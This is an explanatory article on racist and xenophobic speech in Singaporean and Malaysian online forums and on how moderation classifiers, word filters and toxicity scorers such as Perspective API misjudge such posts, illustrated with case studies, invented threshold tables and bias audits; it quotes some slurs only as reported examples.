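# Racism and xenophobia in the online forums of multi-ethnic societies, and how moderation tools handle them

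## What racist and xenophobic speech is, and how a moderation tool judges a post

People on online forums and social media express hostility towards both ethnic groups and foreigners. In countries whose citizens belong to several ethnic groups, the two kinds of hostility overlap because strangers can mistake a citizen from a minority for a newcomer. On most major platforms, software now at least partly decides what happens to such posts. A program scores the text of a post, and the score determines whether the post is published, held for human review, or removed. These programs let through some hateful posts and block some harmless ones, many of which are by or about members of the groups that the rules are meant to protect.

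### Racism, xenophobia and where they merge

Racism is hostility to people for their ethnicity or descent, whether or not they are fellow citizens. Xenophobia is hostility to people for being foreign or being taken to be foreign. Either can occur without the other. Someone in Singapore who insults a Malay neighbour for being Malay is being racist but not xenophobic, because nobody doubts that the neighbour is a citizen. Xenophobia can also occur between people of the same ethnicity. In May 2021 a Singaporean man shouted at an Indian family on a park bench, accused them of spreading the coronavirus and told them to "go back". The sociologist Kathiravelu (2022), in *Doubly minoritised*, points out that he was ethnically Indian himself. She connects such incidents to friction between an older, mostly Tamil community with working-class roots and wealthier newcomers from northern India.

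No core human rights treaty mentions xenophobia, according to Verfassungsblog's *Forays Into Reality* (2026), which analyzes guidelines that two UN committees issued in February 2026. The guidelines describe xenophobia as casting people as outsiders or enemies who threaten a country's culture, heritage and wealth, and they cover "migrants and others perceived as such". They treat racism and xenophobia as separate but partly overlapping. The UN Human Rights Council's earlier *Xenophobia and its conceptualization, trends and manifestations* also counted "perceived" origins, along with beliefs and practices that make people look like outsiders.

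Events in Singapore in 2026 show why the word "perceived" matters. The country is about three-quarters Chinese, with Malay and Indian minorities, and it depends on foreign labour. In June, after the home affairs ministry acted against anti-Indian content online, many commenters replied that they had nothing against Indian Singaporeans and objected only to Indian nationals who came to work. The Online Citizen's *Public response to MHA's OCHA action on anti-Indian content centres on immigration* (2026) quotes one who wrote, "The issue is not race but immigration and immigrants." Some turned CECA, the acronym of a trade agreement with India, into a pejorative for the workers. The Online Citizen's *Ho Ching calls out racism excuses as online backlash targets immigration policy* (2026) describes a post in which a Facebook commentator named Cheng called the distinction an excuse for racist remarks.

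Three months later, the distinction broke down in online comments about nine Singaporeans who had gone missing in floods in Nepal. Commenters under the news reports looked at the names and faces of the missing and asked whether they "were really Singaporean". One wrote, "I only see Indian faces here" (ThePrint, *Anti-Indian hate surges online after Nepal floods in Singapore*, 2026). *Racist comments targeting Indians ‘shameful’ and cross the line* (Wong Pei Ting, 2026) reported that the police had begun looking into the comments. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong condemned both "prejudice against any community" and "hostility towards foreigners" (Singh, *Singapore never allow prejudice against any community*, 2026).

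The second episode shows that the distinction does little to protect a citizen when strangers have only a name and a photograph to go on. It does not prove the first group insincere, because nobody knows whether the June and September commenters were the same people. Kathiravelu, who drew on interviews with recent Indian migrants and observed online discussion in 2020 and 2021, argues that skin colour has become a convenient marker of outsiders, and that many Indian Singaporeans feel they must make an extra effort to seem local. Holding citizenship does not settle who counts as local either. The South China Morning Post's *From the Indian community to Chinese to Filipinos, Singapore feels the strain* reports that the government had to vouch for the education certificates of a naturalised Singaporean who was born in India and married to a Singaporean.

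A minority of people write these comments. Mathews, Teo and Tay (2026) write in *‘Shameful’ racist comments after Nepal disaster should never become normal in Singapore* that most Singaporeans reject the idea that race decides who belongs.

### Hate speech, offensive speech and toxicity

Hate speech is an attack on a person or group for a protected characteristic, a trait such as race or religion that a law or rulebook shields from attack. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* defines it broadly as any "pejorative or discriminatory language" about people based on who they are, and notes that international law has no universal definition.

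Platforms write their own lists of protected characteristics, and the lists differ in ways that matter for xenophobic posts. *A Survey on Automatic Online Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (Das, Dutta and colleagues, 2024) collected five companies' short definitions of hate speech. Only TikTok's named immigration status, while LinkedIn's was the only one to cover "actual or perceived" race, ethnicity and national origin, which most plainly fits a citizen mistaken for a migrant. Going by those definitions alone, a post against "foreigners" that names no nationality would break TikTok's rule more clearly than Meta's.

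Two neighbouring terms often get mixed up with hate speech. Offensive speech consists of insults or profanity that do not attack a protected group. Toxicity is wider than either: it covers rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make someone leave a discussion. One mild example of each makes the difference easier to see:

- **Hate speech:** a post suggesting that people of a certain religion should not be let into the building.
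- **Offensive speech:** a post calling another member a cheapskate.
- **Toxicity:** a post telling a newcomer that the question wasted everyone's time and that some other forum might suit them better.

The first example, which Das and colleagues use in a slightly different form, contains no rude words. It is implicit hate, which is hate speech that works through stereotype, irony or allusion, without slurs or threats. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) cite a sentence that names no group but claims that a person's worth varies with the melanin in their skin. The Nepal comments are even harder to judge. One of them, "No, they are not our own", would be harmless in a thread about lost umbrellas. A program that receives only those words, without the news story above them, can't tell whether they are hateful.

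Harmless posts can also look hateful. Counter-speech is a reply that challenges hate speech, often by quoting it and so repeating its hateful words. A reclaimed slur is one that members of the group it was used against now use among themselves without hostility. A tool that scores vocabulary will tend to misjudge all of these. Human readers also disagree about many such posts, which makes it harder to say which judgment is correct.

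### One post, from the keyboard to the moderator

HardwareZone, owned by the publisher SPH Media, is a Singapore discussion forum where people write under pseudonyms. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's online safety regulator, requires HardwareZone, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube to account for their safety measures every year. HardwareZone's *2024-2025 Annual Online Safety Report* describes how its moderation tool works.

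When a member submits a comment in a thread about foreign workers, the text goes straight to a classifier, a program that gives a text a score or label. HardwareZone trained its classifier in-house on examples of posts that its moderators considered highly objectionable. The system acts on a comment if the classifier gives it a "harmful" score above a certain level, called the threshold. If the score is below the threshold, the comment appears in the thread.

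If the score is above the threshold, the forum "unapproves" the post at once, so it doesn't become public, and sends an alert to the moderation team's queue, which is ranked by score. A moderator then checks the post against the forum's content policy. If it breaks the rules, the moderator removes it permanently and may add a warning or infraction points, which can build up to a ban. Members can ask for a review through a contact page, a feedback forum or email.

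A hateful comment that scores too low stays public until a moderator comes across it or a reader presses the report button attached to every post.

Some other services publish posts before scanning them, and some remove posts with no human involved. Many don't train their own classifier. They send posts to a commercial one from a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or OpenAI, or to Perspective API, a toxicity scorer from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. The customer sees the result but not the model, and often still has to decide what score is too high. Hartmann and colleagues ask providers for better guidance on this choice.

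In late January 2026 HardwareZone updated its model to sort posts into three categories instead of two: highly objectionable, suitable for mature audiences only, and suitable for everyone. Highly objectionable posts are still withheld and sent to moderators. "Mature" posts appear only to readers who have proved through Singpass, the national digital identity system, that they are 18 or older. HardwareZone's examples of mature content include mild insults and edgy jokes that break no rule but depend on local slang or context. Some posts that follow the rules are therefore hidden from anyone who has not verified their age, and users complained about this and about the loss of anonymity, according to The Online Citizen's *HardwareZone’s Singpass age-verification move stirs privacy backlash amid broader online safety push* (2026). A wrong decision harms the author less when the post is placed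 in the middle category, because verified adults can still read it, but this category may also catch far more posts.

### False positives, false negatives and the threshold

A false positive is a harmless post that the tool flags as hateful, and a false negative is a hateful post that it does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful posts that the tool flags.

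Take 100 invented posts, of which 10 are hateful and 90 harmless. The same classifier scores all of them, and only the threshold changes.

| Threshold | Hateful, flagged | Hateful, missed (false negatives) | Harmless, flagged (false positives) | Harmless, passed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 6 | 1 | 89 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| 70% | 7 | 3 | 7 | 83 | 7 of 14 (50%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
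| 50% | 9 | 1 | 21 | 69 | 9 of 30 (30%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |

With the threshold at 90%, almost everything the tool flags is hateful, but it lets through six of the ten hateful posts. At 50% it lets through only one, but it also stops 21 people's harmless posts. No threshold removes both errors, and only a classifier that better separates hateful posts from harmless ones can reduce one error without increasing the other.

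Simple accuracy hides all this. A tool that flagged nothing would be right about 90 of the 100 posts.

Prevalence, the share of all posts that are hateful, matters as much as the threshold. Suppose that on a calmer forum only 10 posts in 1,000 are hateful. At the 70% threshold, the tool still catches 7 of them. It also flags harmless posts at the same rate as before, 7 in every 90, which now comes to 77. Precision drops from 50% to about 8%, though the tool is unchanged. A tool that performs well on a test set with a lot of hate speech can therefore flag mostly harmless posts on a real forum.

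HardwareZone has not published enough figures to fill in such a table. It reports that between April 2024 and March 2025 the forum removed 57 pieces of harmful content proactively and 124 after user reports, although the rows in its table for user reports add up to 129. On either count, user reports led to more than two-thirds of the removals. The report does not give the number of posts that the classifier blocked, or how many of those the moderators later released. It also has no category for race, because the regulator's code divides harmful content into sexual content, violence, suicide and self-harm, cyberbullying, dangers to public health, and vice and organised crime. A racist post could be counted as cyberbullying or violent content, or not counted at all.

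Two other figures, both from IMDA's *Online Safety Assessment Report 2025*, are easy to misread as recall. HardwareZone acted on 93% of the rule-breaking posts that the regulator's testers reported by hand, so the figure measures how well moderators respond to complaints. Facebook detected 90.6% of the "hateful conduct" it acted on in Singapore before any user reported it, but that percentage leaves out every hateful post that Facebook never acted on. IMDA's testers also found posts with "derogatory, and discriminatory terms" that children could easily find on HardwareZone in 2025. Such language was therefore getting past the classifier, though this finding doesn't show how often.

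### Who bears the errors

A false negative, where a tool lets a hostile post through, harms the people the post attacks, and some of them stop taking part. Gaurav, an Indian migrant in Singapore whom Kathiravelu interviewed, said that he and his friends had agreed to stop reading the comments under news posts because they found them hurtful. Hartmann and colleagues call this failure to protect people "under-moderation" and note that it is worse when the missed posts mainly target certain groups.

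A false positive harms the author, who loses a say in the discussion, and the readers who would have seen the post. Hartmann and colleagues call this over-moderation. In their audit, commercial tools wrongly flagged counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and content related to Black, Jewish and Muslim people, among others. Both errors can thus affect the same person. An Indian Singaporean may read an insult that scored just under the threshold, quote it to object, and have the objection blocked.

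The choice of threshold also affects moderators' workload. In the invented example, lowering it from 90% to 50% raises the number of posts waiting for review from 5 to 30 in every 100. Platforms often outsource this review, and Hartmann and colleagues cite pay as low as 1.80 US dollars an hour for work that can damage moderators' mental health. A forum with few moderators may keep its threshold high just to limit their workload, and its users then see more hostile posts.

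## Forums before automated scoring, to 2016

Before classifiers came into common use, forum operators relied on lists of banned words, reports from readers, and moderators, some of them unpaid. *Corrosive Speech* (Soon and Tan, 2013), a report from the Institute of Policy Studies, a think tank at the National University of Singapore, describes what people wrote under those conditions. Soon and Tan chose "corrosive" over "hate" to cover people who were only venting as well as people who meant harm. They argue that both kinds of speech wear away trust between groups over time.

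### Nine incidents in Singapore

In July 2012 Soon and Tan searched for articles and posts about incidents from the previous year and a half, using terms such as "curry incident", "Ferrari" and "Pinoy", a colloquial word for Filipino. They followed links from the results to forums, Facebook pages and YouTube comments, and identified eight main sites. They also interviewed seven bloggers and community leaders. Their report lists nine cases.

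| Year | What happened | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | News spread that an immigrant Chinese family had complained about the smell of an Indian Singaporean neighbour's curry | Anti-foreigner |
| 2011 | A Filipino employee of the National Heart Centre insulted Singaporeans on a politician's Facebook page | Anti-foreigner |
| 2011 | A student from China posted a video mocking Singaporeans | Anti-foreigner |
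| 2012 | A Chinese national crashed his speeding Ferrari into a taxi, killing himself and two others | Anti-foreigner |
| 2012 | A scholarship student from China wrote that Singapore had "more dogs than humans" | Anti-foreigner |
| 2011 | A member of the ruling party's youth wing captioned a photo of Muslim kindergarten pupils "Bus filled with young terrorist trainees?" | Racist |
| 2011 | A website editor re-posted a picture of a pig on the Kaaba, the Muslim shrine in Mecca | Racist |
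| 2011 | A conscript posted anti-Islamic material on Facebook | Racist |
| 2012 | A polytechnic student implied in a tweet that Indians smelled | Racist |

Soon and Tan started from incidents that were already notorious, so they couldn't measure how common such speech was. In their anti-foreigner cases, a foreigner or immigrant did something that angered Singaporeans, and most of the hostility they studied came in the replies. In their racist cases, the original post was hostile and the replies mostly condemned it. Three of those four posts were about Islam, so "racist" here includes hostility to a religion that most Malay Singaporeans share.

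### Why foreigners fared worse than fellow citizens

Hostility to foreigners was concentrated on particular sites, which Soon and Tan call enclaves. The Online Citizen covered the "dogs" remark under the headline "Are Singaporeans too easily offended?" Temasek Times, a more sensational site, announced that people in China agreed with the student. Most of the article's 122 comments were abusive. One reader wrote, "We are dogs, loyal dogs to our country", and called the Chinese cockroaches. According to Soon and Tan, some sites sensationalised their coverage to gain readers and advertising.

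The anger led to campaigns in Facebook groups. One group that wanted the student to lose his scholarship drew 3,580 likes. Another was called "P.R.C. = Please Return to China", and a third declared Filipino professionals unwelcome. Some members wrote about fighting "locusts", and one member told the others not to fear physical confrontation.

It is less clear how much of this led to action offline. Soon and Tan write of "mobilising potential", but none of their nine cases ended in a street fight. The best-known offline action was mild. In August 2011 a Facebook campaign urged families to cook and share a pot of curry. Although Singapore is mostly Chinese, the campaign sided with an Indian household against Chinese newcomers. Citizenship mattered more than ethnicity in that case, but not in the case of the Indian Singaporeans missing in Nepal in 2026.

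Racist posts met a faster and more united response. People from several communities condemned them, and someone filed a police report in all four cases. The polytechnic, the defence ministry and the party's youth wing acted quickly. The authorities also asked the public to stop commenting while the police investigated. Some of those under attack called for restraint too. The kindergarten said it wanted to "turn the page", and the Malay newspaper *Berita Harian* urged its readers to forgive.

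Soon and Tan think that this quick action helped to calm the backlash. That is plausible, but four cases with no comparison group can't establish it. The law probably explains part of the contrast. Singapore's Internet Code of Practice of 1997 prohibited material endorsing "ethnic, racial or religious hatred" but didn't list nationality. In the anti-foreigner cases, institutions punished foreigners. A school expelled the student who made the video, and the university disciplined the one who wrote about dogs. Soon and Tan mention no penalty for the commenters who responded by calling foreigners cockroaches and locusts.

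### Counter-movements and recommendations

Some Singaporeans argued back. A Facebook page called "Stop racism in Singapore" gathered more than 10,000 likes. Opposition to xenophobia was more scattered and came from a few bloggers and individual commenters, including two on HardwareZone. They told other readers to blame immigration policy, not immigrants. One blogger, who used the name Little Fish, started a site to expose xenophobic posts after failing to persuade other sites' editors to correct them.

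Soon and Tan doubted that more laws would help much, since laws can deter people and lead to convictions but do not change attitudes. They recommended teaching internet users how far a "private" remark can travel, and supporting citizens' groups that would treat xenophobia as a public problem, like smoking. They wanted newspapers to examine why people wrote xenophobic posts and to give more space to foreigners' difficulties. Readers could often just ignore a provocateur's post.

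They also wanted each site to regulate itself with its own rules. They specifically asked HardwareZone and its sister site Stomp, which published citizen journalism, to take an explicit stand against racism and xenophobia, moderate more, and ban repeat offenders.

Self-regulation requires moderators, and the smaller sites had few. Richard Wan, co-editor of the political site Temasek Review Emeritus, told Soon and Tan that his volunteer moderators got half a day of training and learned the rest from readers' complaints. They deleted or masked obvious cases such as "China dogs" before publication. Wan admitted that they missed other comments, and the site then depended on readers to report them. When moderators removed a comment, they left a note explaining why. Reader reports are a weak safeguard where most readers agree with the abuse, as the comments on Temasek Times suggest most of its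 readers did.

### A stolen phone in Kuala Lumpur

The July 2015 disturbance at Low Yat Plaza, an electronics mall in Malaysia, shows how little time moderators may have to act. Malaysia has a Malay majority and a Chinese minority that is better off on average. On 11 July, workers at the mall caught a young Malay man who had allegedly stolen a phone worth 800 ringgit. A rumour then spread on social media that a Chinese trader had sold him a counterfeit, and people called for a boycott of "cheating" Chinese traders, according to Malay Mail's *Don’t be ruled by your emotions, PM says after Low Yat riots* (2015). That evening the suspect's companion returned with six others and attacked the workers. By the next night, a crowd of about 200 had gathered outside. The violence that followed injured at least five people, including three journalists. One group of Malays opened a passing driver's door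 and asked whether he was Chinese.

The national police chief said that the seller had committed no fraud, as The Star's *IGP* (2015) reported. A clip on social media showed a group of Chinese attacking a Malay man, but a worker quoted in Malaysiakini's *Low Yat workers upset over 'distorted news'* said that Malay, Chinese and Indian staff had together held the suspect. Chin (2015) reported in *The Sunday Times* that a prominent blogger had passed off a man hurt in an unrelated robbery as a victim of the brawl. The blogger soon took the post down, but some readers had already believed it. Shannon Teoh reported in the same newspaper that false stories also spread among Chinese Malaysians, who shared alarmist messages about Malay gangs planning bloodshed.

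Prime Minister Najib Razak blamed social media for being "too free" and suggested stricter controls, Malay Mail reported. The rumour was surely not the only cause, since a fight had already taken place, activists addressed the crowd, and a pollster interviewed by Teoh pointed to ethnic stereotypes that decades of living together had not removed. But the rumour gave a theft an ethnic meaning that the police and the mall's workers rejected.

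The forum LowYat.net began deleting every thread about the incident on Monday 13 July, hours after the worst of the violence. Deleting every thread also removes any corrections and calls for calm. A list of banned words would not have helped either, because people can write that a shop sold a customer a fake phone without using a slur.

### How a word filter works and where it fails

A word filter checks each comment against a list of banned words and, if it finds a match, blocks the comment or masks the word. Forum operators often shared their lists. *Using Crowdsourcing to Improve Profanity Detection* (Sood, Antin and Churchill, 2012) tested one shared list on 6,354 comments from a social news site. Paid online workers had judged that about 600 of the comments contained profanity. The list caught only about 120 of these, or 20%, and 64% of the comments it flagged contained profanity. A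 longer list that also matched different endings of the same word caught 40% of the profane comments, but only 53% of the comments it flagged contained profanity.

Many writers got past the lists by swapping a letter for a symbol. Sood and colleagues tried to catch them with edit distance, which counts the letters inserted, deleted or changed to turn one word into another. Their first version flagged "shirt" and the names Mike and Ash, so they added a dictionary and a list of first names.

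These figures are for profanity, which is easier to filter than racism because it consists of particular words. Filters face further problems on multi-ethnic forums.

The same written word can be an insult in one context and harmless in another. *Rephrasing Profanity in Chinese Text* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2017) explains that the Chinese character 幹 is a swear word in some uses but also occurs in ordinary words for working and for tree branches. In Singapore, "Pinoy" appeared both in the insult "Pinoy locusts" and in the name of PinoySG, a website for Filipinos living there. A filter that banned the word would have blocked the group's own name.

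People who mix languages, a practice called code-mixing, often spell words from one language in the script of another. Su and colleagues found Taiwanese insults in Mandarin text, written with whatever characters sounded right. One insult could have many spellings, and people kept inventing new ones. Some spellings also matched harmless text. A phrase meaning roughly "what the hell" appears inside the Chinese for "three hours". The team wrote 29 sets of rules that handled about 86% of their test examples correctly, but the rules covered only common types of profanity in one region's mixture of languages.

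A word filter blocks a word regardless of who uses it or why. If a Singaporean forum had banned "dogs" in 2012, it would have blocked the student's insult, but also news reports about it, complaints that quoted it, and the comment from a reader who proudly called Singaporeans loyal dogs. The filter would not have caught text in a screenshot, which is how the tweet about Indians went viral.

**Hostility without slurs.** *Multilingual and Multi-Aspect Hate Speech Analysis* (2019) compares three tweets. The first accuses immigrants of harming society without insulting them directly, the second uses a slur to insult a Hispanic person, and the third contains slurs in a personal story. A filter based on a list of slurs would allow the first and flag the third. It would also have allowed the caption about "terrorist trainees", which contains only words that newspapers print.

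### The first labelled datasets

A different approach is to have people label whole posts and let a program learn which features go with the hateful ones. Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, published an early and influential set of labelled posts. They searched Twitter for 17 terms, including "immigrant", "islam terrorism" and the hashtag of an Australian cooking show that often prompted sexist tweets. From about 136,000 results they labelled 16,914 tweets: 1,972 as racist, 3,383 as sexist and the rest as neither. Besides slurs, their criteria included negatively stereotyping a minority and defending xenophobia.

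Waseem and Hovy then trained a simple classifier on short runs of letters, which still partly match when someone misspells a word. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 74 out of 100, compared with 65 for a version that used whole words. The strongest signs of racism it learned were fragments of "Islam" and "Muslim". Waseem and Hovy knew that "muslims" also occurs in harmless tweets, and quoted one that argued against banning Muslims from entering a country.

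A more basic flaw was that the racist tweets came from only nine users. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) found that a single account had written 1,915 of them, or 99%. A program trained on these tweets could do well by learning that person's favourite topics and phrases. The usual test would not reveal this, because researchers split the dataset into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, so the same author appears in both the training and the test data. Two later teams even gave their models information about each tweet's author, which helped on this dataset, the only one they tested.

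Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the dataset to see what it would learn, treating racist and sexist tweets together as abuse. They ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport, a frequent subject of the sexist examples. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, though at most 5% were. Its F1 score was about 80 on the original data and between 53 and 62 on five other datasets. Those datasets also differ in source and subject, so the drop does not measure how much harm the single author did, but it shows that the original score was a poor guide to the classifier's performance elsewhere.

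Wiegand and colleagues suggest limiting the number of posts from any one author. With a limit of 50, fewer than 70 racist tweets would have remained in their copy of the dataset, too few to teach a program much about racism.

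## Toxicity classifiers and their bias against group names and dialects, 2017 to 2019

Waseem and Hovy did most of their tweet labelling themselves, which limited how many tweets they could cover. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation and Jigsaw instead paid thousands of online workers to judge comments, and Jigsaw used the method to build Perspective API, a toxicity scorer that many websites adopted. The new classifiers recognised ordinary insults fairly well, but they also gave high toxicity scores to harmless comments that named certain groups and to harmless posts in African American English.

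### How Perspective API worked

In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) developed the method on comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Fewer than 1% of the 37,611 comments in their random sample contained a personal attack, which left few examples of attacks for training a classifier, so they added 78,126 comments that users had posted around the time Wikipedia blocked them for personal attacks. About 17% of the added comments were attacks. At least ten paid annotators judged each comment.

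The annotators often disagreed, and Wulczyn and colleagues labeled each comment with the share of annotators who saw an attack, such as 0.7 for seven out of ten. The classifier predicted each label from short runs of letters or words, and training adjusted the weight of each run to reduce the error. Its score for a new comment estimated the share of annotators who would call it an attack. These scores predicted the majority view of ten annotators slightly better than the pooled judgment of three other annotators did.

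At the chosen threshold, precision and recall were both 63%, and the tool flagged 0.34% of harmless comments (the false positive rate).

Wulczyn and colleagues admitted that they knew little about their 4,053 annotators, whose idea of an attack might differ from Wikipedia editors'. Annotators could mark an attack as quoted or reported, but the study didn't use that answer, so its labels didn't distinguish someone who made an insult from someone who complained about it.

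In 2017 Jigsaw launched Perspective, a free service that scored the toxicity of comments from 0 to 1. Its annotators judged toxicity, not just personal attacks, and labelled comments "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". According to XYZ's *Machine Learning Harassment*, the training comments came from Wikipedia, *The New York Times*, *The Economist* and *The Guardian*. *The New York Times* used the scores to help human moderators, and Jigsaw advised against removing comments with no human involved. Most customers set their threshold between 0.7 and 0.9, Jigsaw told VentureBeat for *How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity*.

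The service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, according to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a review written ahead of the service's closure at the end of 2026. They also explain why its scores were easy to misread. A Jigsaw engineer told VentureBeat that the scores were probabilities, but Jigsaw had adjusted them on a set of comments that was half toxic and half harmless. If a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance of toxicity in that set, it would mean only about a 44% chance on a forum where 8% of comments are toxic, even if the forum's toxic and harmless comments were otherwise like those in the set.

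### How a group's name becomes a sign of toxicity

Outsiders noticed problems with Perspective within months. In August 2017, a developer argued in the ConceptNet blog post *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google* (2017) that Perspective had learned negative associations with black people, Mexicans, Islam and names uncommon among white Americans. The developer blamed word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent a word based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Fortune (2017) reported that Jigsaw responded to the wider criticism by calling Perspective an "early-stage machine learning technology that will naturally improve over time".

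Jigsaw's own researchers traced much of the problem to the labelled comments. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) examined 127,820 Wikipedia comments that annotators had labelled as toxic or not. They counted identity terms (words that name a group, such as "Muslim" or "gay"). The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

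These percentages suggest that comments containing "gay" were about six times as likely to be toxic as the average comment. About 9.6% of the comments in a test sample from the same source were toxic. If the training comments had the same share, about 12,300 of them were toxic, and 3% of those, or roughly 370, contained "gay". About 640 comments in the whole dataset contained the word, so around 58% of them were toxic.

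During training, each time the classifier scores a toxic comment containing "gay" too low, the program raises the weights of the words in the comment, including "gay". Harmless comments containing "gay" lower its weight, but there are fewer of them. A classifier given only the fact that a comment contains "gay" would do best to score it at about 0.58.

A good classifier also uses the other words in a comment, and could learn that "gay" is harmless in one sentence and part of an insult in another. To learn this, it needs enough harmless examples that treating the word itself as a sign of toxicity would cause many errors in training. Dixon and colleagues' dataset had too few. "I am a gay man" then gets a high toxicity score because its remaining words provide almost no evidence either way. The problem is worst for short comments, which contain little else to offset the identity term. Toxic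 comments in the dataset also tended to be short.

This can happen even when most of the comments containing a term are not toxic. "Muslim" appeared in 0.2% of toxic comments and 0.1% of all comments, so by the same calculation roughly a fifth of the comments containing it were toxic, which is still twice the average. The difference was much smaller for "black", which appeared in 0.7% of toxic comments and 0.6% of all comments.

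Jigsaw slides published by Data Council give examples of toxicity scores from a carelessly trained model. "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82, and a one-sentence definition of a Muslim scored 0.46. With a threshold of 0.7, a website would have held back the festival announcement but published the definition. The definition's score would still matter on a site that used a lower threshold or sorted comments by score.

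### A test with one word changed

An ordinary test set can't show this bias clearly, because comments that mention one group differ in many other ways from those that mention another. Dixon and colleagues therefore wrote sentence templates and inserted different identity terms into them. "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" is harmless and "I hate all ___" is toxic, whatever the term. This produced 77,000 short texts, half of them toxic. If a classifier flags a harmless template with "gay" in it but not with "tall" or "Canadian", the word itself must have caused the error.

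To correct this, they added harmless examples of the terms that were most over-represented in toxic comments. They took 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, assuming that encyclopedia text is rarely toxic. In a check of 1,000 passages, 99.5% were harmless. The additions brought the toxic share of comments containing each term into line with the average, separately for short and long comments. By the rough calculation above, "gay" alone would have needed about 3,200 of the added passages.

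They trained three kinds of model, ten times each: one on the original comments, one with the chosen passages added, and one with 4,620 random Wikipedia passages added. For each identity term, they measured how far its false positive rate was from the overall rate, then added up the gaps. The total fell by 29% with the chosen passages and rose slightly with the random ones. Adding non-toxic text therefore helped only when it contained the identity terms. The models' performance on ordinary comments barely changed, but most of the variation in false positive rates between terms remained.

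The test's terms included "Indian", "Chinese", "Mexican" and "Muslim", but no general words for outsiders, such as "immigrant" or "foreigner". This gap matters for multi-ethnic forums because a classifier could pass the test and still rate every comment about immigration as likely to be toxic.

### Three ways to compare scores

A false positive rate depends on the threshold, and Perspective's customers chose different ones. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) proposed measures that depend only on the order of the scores. They build on a standard measure called AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means some threshold separates the two kinds perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than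 chance.

Suppose that a classifier gives these invented scores to twelve comments.

| | Harmless comments | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Do not mention Muslims | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.90 |
| Mention Muslims | 0.40, 0.65, 0.75 | 0.80, 0.85, 0.95 |

**Subgroup AUC** uses only the comments that mention the group. Three harmless and three toxic comments make nine pairs, and the toxic comment scores higher in all nine, so the subgroup AUC is a seemingly perfect 1.

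**BPSN AUC** ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares toxic comments that don't mention the group with harmless ones that do. The harmless comment at 0.40 scores below all three toxic comments, the one at 0.65 below two, and the one at 0.75 below one, so six of the nine pairs are in the correct order, or 0.67. A low value suggests false positives for comments that mention the group.

**BNSP AUC** ("background negative, subgroup positive") compares harmless comments that don't mention the group with toxic ones that do. All nine pairs are in the right order, so the value is 1. A low value would suggest false negatives among comments that mention the group.

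At a threshold of 0.5, this classifier would correctly classify every comment that doesn't mention Muslims, but would flag two of the three harmless comments that do. At 0.78, it would correctly classify every comment that mentions Muslims, but would miss two toxic comments about other things. No single threshold suits both groups, and the subgroup AUC alone would not have shown this.

Borkan and colleagues used these measures to compare Perspective's first toxicity model with its sixth, which Jigsaw had trained with added harmless examples. On the template sentences, the BPSN AUC rose from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual" and from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay". The 0.43 is worse than chance and means that the first model usually scored harmless sentences containing "homosexual" higher than toxic sentences about other groups.

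For "black", the BPSN AUC was almost perfect in both versions, but another measure, which compares harmless sentences only with other harmless sentences, showed that the bias had grown. In the first model, a harmless sentence containing "black" scored higher for toxicity than a randomly chosen harmless one about 76% of the time. In the sixth model, this happened about 82% of the time. The BPSN AUC missed the change because it was too small to push many of these sentences above toxic ones.

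Templates are simple, so the team also tested both models on real comments. They used 1.8 million from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that had shut down, and had annotators record which groups were mentioned in 450,000 of them. Annotators can catch phrases such as "people who do not believe in any god", which a search for identity terms would miss. The tests on real comments found more bias than those on templates. Scores were most skewed towards toxicity for comments about black, gay and Jewish people, and least for those about men, Christians and Asians.

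The sixth model did better than the first on short comments, where Jigsaw had added most of its examples, but barely better across comments of all lengths. It did not improve on short comments about black or Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no examples. Adding examples helps the groups that someone has thought to include. The annotators' list covered gender, sexual orientation, religion, race and disability, but not nationality or immigration status, so this test also provided little evidence about xenophobia.

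Rebalancing the training data could also make a classifier flag more harmless comments, whether or not they mentioned an identity. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, trained several models on the Civil Comments data, where 14.9% of comments that mentioned an identity were toxic, compared with 6.8% of the others. The false positive rate was two to three times as high for comments that mentioned an identity. They then added generated examples and resampled the data so that toxic and harmless comments, with and without identities, were equally common. In their simplest model the relative gap narrowed, but the false positive rate rose from 3% to 10% for comments that mentioned an identity and from 1% to 6% for the rest.

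Later audits still find this bias. In 2025, Hartmann and colleagues showed that five commercial services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech.

### African American English

A classifier can also penalise people for their dialect, even if they name no group. African American English (AAE) is a dialect common among black Americans, though not limited to them. Some words that are rude in other kinds of English are ordinary in AAE. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) tested Perspective on the sentence "I saw him yesterday", which scored 6% for toxicity. The AAE version, "I saw his ass yesterday", scored 95%, although AAE speakers understand it as harmless.

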